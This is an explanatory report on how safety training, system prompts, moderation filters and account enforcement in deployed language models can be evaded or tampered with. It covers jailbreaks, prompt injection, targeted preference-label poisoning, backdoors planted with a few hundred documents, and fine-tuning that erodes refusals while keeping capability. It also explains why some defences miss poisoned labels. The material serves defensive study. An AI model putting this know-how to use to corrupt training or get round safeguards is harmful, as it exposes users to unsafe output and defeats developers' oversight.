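# Adversarial manipulation of safety training, system prompts and moderation filters in deployed language models

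## The layers that shape a deployed model's answers and who can change them

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. This training gives it many abilities, and its developer does not want it to use all of them for everyone who asks. A model deployed as a chatbot, coding tool or office assistant therefore has several layers of control. Safety training, which follows the first training on text, teaches the model what to refuse and how to behave. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, the company running the chatbot, places before every conversation. Filters are separate classifiers that block or flag the model's inputs or outputs. Account enforcement tracks a customer's activity over time and can restrict or suspend the account.

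Manipulation means deliberately making one of these layers act against its declared purpose. A user may get a model to give an answer that its rules forbid, an employee may rewrite a system prompt, or an outsider may plant text where a developer will collect it for training. The same layers also fail by accident, and the two can look alike to users, who see only the answer.

### One request, from question to answer

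Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot that runs on a model rented from a provider, the company that hosts the model. A customer asks the chatbot whether two cold remedies are safe to take together.

The chain's software first puts the system prompt in front of the question. The prompt might tell the model that it works for a pharmacy, should keep to medicines and should send urgent cases to a doctor. Because the prompt is only text, it blocks nothing by itself, and its effect depends on the model's training. It was written before the conversation began, so it cannot adapt to the person asking. Providers also use system prompts in their own products. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps open every conversation with one, which supplies recent information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually.

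The next layer is the input filter, such as the one Microsoft runs alongside the models it sells through its cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classifiers check each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade its severity from safe to high. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to give what its rules forbid, and for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text pose as the user's or operator's own. If the grade reaches the operator's threshold, the filter blocks the request and returns an error message to the software. The filter acts on the prompt's wording alone, before the model answers, so it can't tell whether a question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller comes from a worried parent or from someone in danger.

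Next, the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched, all in one stream. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

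Safety training also happens at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained on people's preferences. The result is a set of tendencies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can look up the rule that produced a given refusal.

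The model keeps no record of earlier conversations either. Microsoft calls its hosted models stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or answers. If a user has tried the same forbidden request in ten earlier conversations, those attempts don't affect the model's next answer unless another part of the system supplies the history.

The output filter runs the same kind of classifier over the answer. Its advantage is that it judges what the model actually wrote, but how much it can block depends on when the chatbot shows the answer. If the chatbot waits for the complete answer, the filter can hold all of it back. If the chatbot shows the answer piece by piece, as most people are used to, the stream stops at the first piece the filter catches, and the user has already read what came before. OpenAI likewise checks inputs and outputs in both its text and voice models. Some newer filters examine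 more than words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. It also mentions a monitor that checks a model's reasoning and actions when the model uses software tools, and that can halt the task.

The last and slowest layer relies on account records. Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for recurring behaviour, which no single request can reveal. According to Microsoft, a larger volume of severe content or repeated jailbreak attempts make a high abuse score more likely. Flagged exchanges may then go to an automated reviewer, usually another language model, and to a human reviewer where necessary. This can lead to slower service or a suspended account, but only long after the user has received the answers.

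The sequence is not entirely linear, since records from one conversation can alter the next. OpenAI trains its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations because, in the hardest cases, no single message reveals the user's intent.

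The system card also states that OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers that surround it in production, so the results describe only one layer. Figures for a model and for a product can differ a great deal, and press reports seldom specify which they are quoting.

### Tampering, evasion and plain error

An attacker can manipulate a layer by tampering, which changes its training data, weights, prompt text or settings, or by evasion, which supplies an input that the unchanged layer fails on. In the pharmacy, a marketing employee tampers with the system prompt if they quietly add a line telling the chatbot to recommend the house brand, whether or not it is suitable. A customer evades the chatbot's rules if they invent a cover story to get advice that the rules forbid.

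A chatbot can give wrong answers without anyone manipulating it. Some errors are random. A model picks its words partly by chance, so two customers can type the same question about cold remedies and one of them gets the wrong dose. The mistake may disappear if that customer asks again. Other errors are systematic and keep recurring. If the chain sets its self-harm filter too strictly, the chatbot may turn away every customer whose question contains the word "overdose", including a parent who wants to avoid one, until somebody changes the setting.

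These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. The tampered prompt and the badly set filter both produce the same fault for everyone, day after day, and only a record of who changed what, and why, will distinguish them. An attacker may also exploit random error by repeating a request until the model happens to make a mistake, which still counts as evasion.

If Microsoft's filter is offline or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the reply includes an error notice. Letting text through during an accidental outage is a design decision. A developer whose software never checks for the notice has built in a systematic error that will occur at every outage.

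### Who can reach which layer

In the table below, "inputs only" means that a party can try to evade the layer but cannot change it. "Direct" means that a party can change the layer and so could tamper with it, although most people with this access use it for its proper purpose.

| Party | Safety training | System prompt | Filters | Account enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Inputs only, though their ratings may enter later training | Inputs only | Inputs only | Their own conduct feeds the record |
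| Authors of outside text, such as web pages | Inputs only, when a model reads the text | Inputs only | Inputs only | None |
| Suppliers of training data or ready-made models | Direct, through the data or weights they supply | None | Direct, if their data trains the classifier | None |
| Customers who build on or fine-tune a model | Direct, for their own version | Direct, for their own product | Direct, within the provider's limits | Little; some obtain approval for reduced monitoring |
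| Staff | Direct, as far as their permissions go | Direct, as far as their permissions go | Direct, as far as their permissions go | Direct, as far as their permissions go |
| Intruders | Whatever the stolen access opens | Whatever the stolen access opens | Whatever the stolen access opens | Whatever the stolen access opens |
| The provider itself | Full | Full, in its own products | Full | Full |

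Developers gather training text from all over the internet, so anyone who runs a website may be supplying data without knowing it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in most cases no single entity controls all of the data behind a model. The raters whose preferences guide RLHF also supply training data, and at times so do ordinary users. OpenAI, for example, has used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as a training signal.

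According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can adjust the severity thresholds but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Customers can attach a filter configuration to a deployment, replace it at any time, or specify a different one for a single request. They can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which may strengthen or weaken the effects of its safety training. Microsoft tests the fine-tuned version for harmful answers and records whether it is fit to deploy. If a developer has released a model's weights for download, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and run it without such a check, a provider's filter or an account record.

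A provider can manipulate its own product, because the definition of manipulation depends on declared purpose. Changing the system prompt in line with what the provider has told users is maintenance, but quietly making the chatbot serve some other end is manipulation, and the provider has every permission it needs to do it. Outsiders have limited means of telling the two apart. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for each current model, which it is not required to do, but the published version covers only some chats with web search turned off, and other chats run on unpublished versions.

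The damage a party can do depends on its access, how soon its changes take effect, and how many conversations they reach.

A change to a system prompt can take effect quickly and widely, but only within the product that uses that prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI wanted to undo an unwelcome shift in the behaviour of GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model. It pushed out a new system prompt late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Somebody with the same access could corrupt a system prompt just as quickly. When Anthropic updates the prompt in Claude's apps, the change does not affect companies that build on Claude through its programming interface.

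Changing safety training, by contrast, requires training the model again. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new training and a round of tests before launch. Corrupted training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases that model. Its effects then reach every product built on the model, including the pharmacy's, and editing a settings page can't remove them.

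Customers can change their moderation filter settings at any time, and a setting can apply to one request or a whole deployment. If the provider changes the classifier itself, the change affects everyone who relies on it. Account enforcement has the narrowest reach, a single account or subscription, and happens only after a pattern has built up and a review has confirmed it.

Evasion works immediately because the attacker doesn't have to change the system first. In the simplest case, it affects one conversation. But some attacks work across many different requests, or on models other than the one they were found on, and a web page with hidden instructions can reach every conversation in which a model reads it.

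### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's AI 100-2 is the closest thing the field has to an agreed vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security published the current edition in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than send requests.

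For generative systems, the kind that produce text or images, they list four goals:

- *Availability breakdown*: disrupting other people's use of the system.
- *Integrity violation*: making it produce what the attacker wants in place of what it is for.
- *Privacy compromise*: extracting restricted information, such as training data or a confidential system prompt.
- *Misuse enablement*: getting round the restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

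Three of these come from ordinary computer security. The fourth, which includes jailbreaks, is specific to generative AI. Prompt injection can serve any of the four. Its victim is typically the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

The four capabilities correspond closely to the rows of the table. Users have *query access*. People who write outside text have *resource control*, meaning control over material the model takes in while it runs. People who supply data have *training data control*, and anyone who can fine-tune a model or alter its weights has *model control*. Attackers can use the first two capabilities for evasion and the last two for tampering.

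This report uses "evasion" for attacks on both a chatbot's filters and its model, because they are the same kind of act. NIST uses the word only for attacks on predictive systems, which sort or forecast things, and calls attacks on generative models "direct prompting attacks" or "indirect prompt injection". A chatbot's filters are usually classifiers, which are predictive systems by NIST's definition, while the model between them is generative.

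The other, more serious gap is that none of the four capabilities describes an employee who opens a settings page and rewrites the system prompt, or an intruder who does so with a stolen password. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to traditional cybersecurity and exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Both exclusions are reasonable in a document about machine learning, but as a result the standard vocabulary covers evasion and poisoning (tampering with training data) in detail, includes little about altered prompts and filter settings, and offers no way to compare any of these with error.

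The taxonomy groups defences by stage, from training through evaluation to deployment, and includes most of the layers in the pharmacy example. However, a filter built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. If so, the two layers together protect little better than one, even if each does well when tested alone.

### The official view on immunity

In December 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research and audits for Congress, published a short overview titled *Malicious Use Of Generative AI*. It concludes that "no current generative AI systems are immune" to misuse, even with safeguards, because they cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. The GAO adds that safeguards need continuous development and that developers' incentives favour performance over security.

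This is an official position more than a new finding. GAO notes that its overview is not an audit product, and the only outside work it references is the NIST taxonomy, so the claim depends on NIST's reasons. Much of modern cryptography has been proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for the algorithms in today's AI systems, whose defences developers adopt because they appear to work. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will bring out that behaviour. Such a prompt still exists after training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

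Providers' conduct since then fits this view. In September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, and in the same announcement described a round-the-clock programme to deal with new jailbreaks. Still, immunity is a strict standard, and a system that gives way to one attempt in ten million fails it just as one that gives way to half of all attempts does. The theoretical result shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long it would take to find. Vassilev and colleagues themselves defend adversarial testing because it can raise the effort required beyond what most attackers are able or willing to make.

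## Preference training and corrupted feedback

Much of safety training depends on people outside the company, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Some of their choices are wrong, and a few may be wrong on purpose. Because of how developers turn these comparisons into model behaviour, training can tolerate many random errors but far fewer that someone has deliberately selected.

### From comparisons to behaviour

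In RLHF, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one by a criterion such as harmlessness. Each preference record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Public collections hold about 10,000 to 300,000 records, as Shen, Sharma and Qin note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024).

The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

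P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Turned round, the gap is the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If they prefer A three times out of four, it is ln 3, about 1.1. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

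average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and without it, training would push the language model towards answers that score well but are poorly written.

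Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative since 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score gap with this:

β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gave it. An answer's score therefore measures how much more likely the model has become to write it. DPO takes less compute than RLHF. With DPO, every label also affects the deployed model directly, whereas in RLHF a label affects it only through the reward model.

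Outsiders can supply every part of the preference data. Contractors' staff write prompts and rank answers. Sometimes people write the answers too. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, takes both answers in each pair from Reddit. Many developers start from one of a few popular public datasets, and some use other language models as raters. Users contribute when a company trains on their ratings, as OpenAI has done.

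### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy chatbot for something it should refuse, and raters prefer the refusal to a compliant answer 90% of the time. The odds are nine to one, so the fitted reward gap is ln 9, about 2.2.

Flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves 81 of every 90 choices that favoured refusal unchanged and switches one of the 10 that favoured compliance to refusal. The preference for refusal falls from 90% to 82%, and the gap shrinks to ln(82/18), about 1.5. With 30% of labels flipped, the preference is 66% and the gap about 0.7. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels turns a preference p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which stays on the same side of one half as long as ε is below 50%. With enough comparisons, random flips below that share therefore weaken a preference without reversing it. But a preference of 55% shrinks to 52% under 30% flips, and in a few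 dozen comparisons chance alone could reverse it.

Errors concentrated on one topic can reverse the reward model's preference on that topic. Suppose raters prefer refusal 90% of the time across 10,000 comparisons, including the 200 on a single topic. If all 200 labels are reversed, the preference for refusal on that topic becomes 10% and the gap becomes −2.2, so the reward model scores compliance above refusal. This takes 2% of the labels, a fifth of the number in the random case. On a clean test set with the same mix of topics, the reward model's agreement with raters falls only from 90% to 88.4%. A developer who watches only the overall figure could easily miss the change.

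The example treats each topic as separate, but real reward models generalize across topics. Honest comparisons on neighbouring topics might therefore limit such an error, or the error might spread to those topics. Even without an attacker, one badly worded guideline about overdose questions could lead honest raters to produce the same 200 wrong labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a deliberate attack, in which flipping labels only on one topic trains the reward model to have the wrong preferences on that topic.

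### How much random noise training tolerates

Preference data is noisy before anyone tampers with it. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 73% and 76% from two earlier projects. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices are wrong, and finds similar rates for AI raters. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure at 39% of 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harm. Some of this noise is honest disagreement, since sensible people can differ over which of two mediocre answers is better.

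Gao and colleagues at Google measured how much noise in preference data harms a model's performance. They trained a reward model of 11 billion parameters and treated its choices as correct. They then used DPO to train a model of 770 million parameters on comparisons in which between 5% and 50% of the choices were wrong, and counted how often its answers beat those it gave before DPO training. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations.

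Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model on balance at 45% noise, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. These percentages count all wrong labels, including those already in the dataset. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels in a dataset that is already 30% wrong, for example, raises the total to 34%. Existing errors therefore reduce how much noise can be added before training does harm.

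Shen and colleagues examined reward models instead. They flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is generous, because a reward model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random, so 79% can be close to chance. The more useful finding is that the models became less confident as more labels were flipped, with predicted probabilities gathering around 0.5. This is the shrinking gap in the worked example. Even when a reward model still scores the right response higher, a smaller gap gives reinforcement learning less reward to offset the drift penalty, so the final model moves less far towards refusing.

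Safety judgments seem to hold up better than most when training labels are corrupted. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark with a quarter of its training labels randomised and 0.757 with half randomised. Its score on the safety questions fell only from 0.885 to 0.878. Some randomised labels are right by chance, so the share of wrong labels was lower than a quarter or a half. Raters may find it easier to say which answer is dangerous than which is better written.

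Random flips do more damage in other subjects. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, random flips of 10%, 20% and 30% lowered ordinary DPO's win rate from 58.7% to 56.2%, 47.6% and 42.1%. There is therefore no single safe level of noise, but random flips of 10% or less did no serious damage in any of these experiments.

### The same number of flips, placed differently

Two experiments from 2026 keep the number of flipped preference labels fixed and vary only which labels are flipped. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's comparisons. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected answers from 63.3% to 62.3%. When the 10% depended on length, so that shorter answers looked better, accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to chance. Accuracy was higher, at 54.3%, with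 20% flipped this way, so the individual figures are not very reliable, but length-dependent flips did more damage than random ones at every level tested. Hurried raters who prefer short answers could produce much the same pattern, so the experiment tests systematic error as much as tampering.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons (30%) from the Stanford dataset. They flipped comparisons at random in one version, flipped those with the most influence on training in another, and chose flips to pull the model towards a particular unwanted behaviour in a third. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained on clean data, where zero means no difference.

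| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the most influential pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO without the most influential pairs, held closer to its starting point | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Targeted flips moved the ordinary model seven times as far as random flips did. The correction in the second row assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. It removed three quarters of the effect of random flips but made targeted flips almost four times as harmful. A developer who corrects for random noise when the flips are targeted can therefore end up worse off than one who does nothing.

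The defence in the third row limits the targeted attack, but it also shifts the model when no labels have been flipped. In smaller tests with only 5% targeted flips, this shift was larger than the damage from the attack. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They also trained a simple linear model on top of a frozen text encoder, and measured distance from the clean result rather than harm to users. The experiment does establish that tolerance measured with random flips cannot be taken as tolerance to an adversary.

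### How little poisoning has sufficed

Attackers in poisoning studies usually have a narrower aim than making the whole model worse. In an early landmark study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used corrupted preference data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Corrupting 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, cut a reward model's accuracy at spotting the harmful answer from 75% to 44% on prompts with the cue. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held steady, even with 10% of the data corrupted.

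Getting the behaviour into the finished chat model required corrupting about 5% of the feedback, in Llama 2 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to the last step of RLHF, in which the language model writes its own answers and the attacker can no longer label them. Those models are three years old, and the result is now more useful for explaining the mechanism than for its thresholds.

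Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the final reinforcement learning step of RLHF, and less poisoned data seems to be enough to corrupt the model. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of DPO's preference data was enough to create a harmful backdoor, and another in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

The cue does not have to be secret either. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on instruction data (prompts paired with example answers) rather than preference data. The data included a small share of toxic answers to prompts in African American English. With about 1% of the data poisoned, the smaller model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its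 answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The model would have passed a safety test written only in standard English, and ordinary users would have received the toxic answers.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that a bigger dataset did not protect models by diluting the poison, although the percentages reported above suggest that it would. The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's pretraining data, the text used in the first stage of training, included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the cue appeared, but the attack failed with 100.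 The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data. The hidden behaviour in these experiments was compliance with harmful requests.

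A proof cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) seems to contradict this. It shows that an attacker who misleads preference training by adding comparisons needs a number of them proportional to the size of the dataset. The two results probably concern different aims. An attacker who wants to change the model's general behaviour has to outweigh the honest comparisons, which are more numerous in a larger dataset. If the behaviour depends on a rare cue, hardly any honest examples contain that cue, so there is little to outweigh.

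The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Their experiment does not show how many documents a more harmful backdoor would need to survive every later stage of training. In a related test, a backdoor that made the model switch languages faded slowly as training continued on clean text. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that corruption that looks negligible at each training stage can succeed when combined across stages, so testing one stage at a time understates the risk.

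Training can survive about 30% random noise, while 0.5% chosen corruption can defeat it. These figures measure different outcomes, so they don't show that deliberate corruption is sixty times as potent as random noise. The noise studies measure average quality over many prompts, which 0.5% of poisoned data doesn't change, while the poisoning studies measure only responses to prompts with the cue. It is more useful to compare how easily each problem is detected, since ordinary tests reveal random noise by the time it does serious damage but don't reveal a successful backdoor.

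### From the laboratory to commercial pipelines

Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models and public datasets. Shen and colleagues observe that developers of leading models stress the quality of their preference data in technical reports but give little or no detail about it. Outsiders generally cannot tell how many raters see each comparison, what share of the data one rater supplies, or which records the developer discards.

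Some features of the experiments make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. Researchers edit the dataset directly, so every poisoned record reaches the training run, whereas a real attacker has to get hired or have their text collected, and then evade any filtering by the company. Rando and Tramèr assume that the rater who ranks the answers also wrote the prompt, and that the developer reuses the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They took both assumptions from the procedure Anthropic published in 2022, which developers may no longer follow. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than the poisoning of web pages.

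On the other hand, one rater could plausibly do a couple of hundred comparisons, whatever share of the total they make up. If the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant for larger models, the size of a commercial dataset gives little protection. This is uncertain, because the largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial product, but they did so through the fine-tuning service open to any customer, so that result is not evidence about OpenAI's own data collection.

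The direction of these findings should carry over to commercial pipelines better than the numbers. Concentrated errors reverse a preference that scattered errors only weaken, and that arithmetic is the same in a commercial pipeline. The thresholds of 0.3%, 5% or 250 documents are specific to particular models, datasets and behaviours. None of these studies documents a real attack on a company's preference data, so they are evidence about what an attacker with access could do, but not about how often anyone gets that access.

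### Defences

The simplest check on raters is to mix in comparisons whose answers the developer already knows. This soon exposes careless raters, but it exposes a dishonest one only if the known comparisons cover the topic on which that rater is giving false ratings.

Agreement between raters has a similar limit. Suppose honest raters agree 75% of the time. If one rater flips 5% of their labels at random, their agreement with colleagues falls to 72.5%, and the developer would need about 1,200 comparisons also rated by someone else before the drop could be distinguished from chance. If those flips instead cover every label on one topic, agreement on that topic falls from 75% to 25%, which a dozen or so comparisons would reveal if the developer calculated agreement by topic. Breaking down the reward model's accuracy by topic also takes little work and would catch the error in the worked example.

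When several people rate each comparison, one dishonest vote seldom decides the label. However, this multiplies the cost, and discarding every disputed comparison would remove many hard cases along with the bad labels. Rando and Tramèr suggest a cheaper change: having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that neither controls the whole record.

Developers can also clean the data statistically. Gao and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence comparisons helped against some kinds of noise, but increasing the drift penalty did not help and sometimes hurt. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model, and that reversing or softening suspect labels improved it. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is right, wrong or a near-tie. It outperformed the methods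 it was compared with at every tested rate of randomly flipped labels, from 5% to 30%.

Tests of this sort rely on natural or random noise. The methods also tend to assume that wrong labels look doubtful, but poisoned labels may not. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the reward model grew more confident in the wrong answer as the number of poisoned examples rose, so a filter that removes low-confidence labels might well keep them. Patterned errors cause similar problems. When Cho and colleagues tested an existing method designed for noisy labels, its accuracy fell from 62.1% to 49.2% as length-dependent flips rose from 10% to 20%, ending below that of ordinary DPO. Their own method held up better but was poor at identifying wrong labels. When 20% of all labels were wrong, 30% of the labels in the fifth of comparisons it rated least reliable were wrong, so deleting that fifth would remove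 mostly good data.

Provenance means keeping a record of who supplied each comparison, when, and under which instructions. It helps distinguish error from tampering, though it cannot show that a label is right. If everyone who worked from the same guideline made the same mistake, the guideline probably caused it. If the mistakes trace back to one rater or one downloaded file, the developer has a reason to investigate, and can remove that source and train again. Provenance works best for paid raters, whom the developer can identify, and worst for text from the open web, where the name on a page may be false or missing. It helps only once somebody suspects a problem, and finding a backdoor in a finished model is a separate, harder task.

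## Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

A customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary, harmless examples may weaken or remove its refusals without meaning to or noticing.

Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its chatbot on 1,600 of its best customer-service answers. This training adjusts the same weights that produce the chatbot's refusals, and since none of the examples contains a refusal, nothing rewards the chatbot for continuing to refuse. But the examples don't cover chemistry or French either, and fine-tuning usually does much less damage to the chatbot's abilities in those subjects.

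### A few tokens deep

One explanation is that safety training changes little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this by comparing 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers began that version's answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Models learn from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get good results by teaching only the opening.

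To see whether it had done so, the team took a set of harmful answers and went through them token by token (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time). At each position they measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They called this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

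P(answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Pushing the first factor close to zero brings the product close to zero, even if the second factor stays as high as it was before safety training. If later training raises the first factor again, little else keeps the product low.

Later work supports the measurement but suggests a different interpretation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the shallow pattern mathematically for both DPO and training on example answers. However, models appear to remain able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning weakens their refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in eight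 chat models. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore intervened directly, copying the final layer's activity from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer starts. This restored 96.9% of the original model's margin in favour of refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. So the shallow part of safety training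 seems to be the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Cao and colleagues' study is also the broadest recent test of accidental weakening. It covered models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The five training sets contained nothing harmful. Three were collections of general or coding instructions with answers, and the other two were school mathematics and medical exam questions. Most runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, which needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

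Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular instruction collection, raised it by at least that much in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. Fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions mostly changed compliance by a few points, although mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. The pharmacy's customer-service answers are closer to Alpaca, the riskier kind of data.

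Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca examples.

| Training | Harmful answers | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

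The full fine-tuning here was harsh enough to leave the model scoring 28% on a four-option test, which is close to guessing, and a customer would probably notice that the model had broken. The LoRA results are more worrying, because after 5,000 examples the model had lost many of its refusals but little of its knowledge. Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. One version gave no harmful answers after training on 256 additional safety examples, but after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples it gave harmful answers 85.7% of the time.

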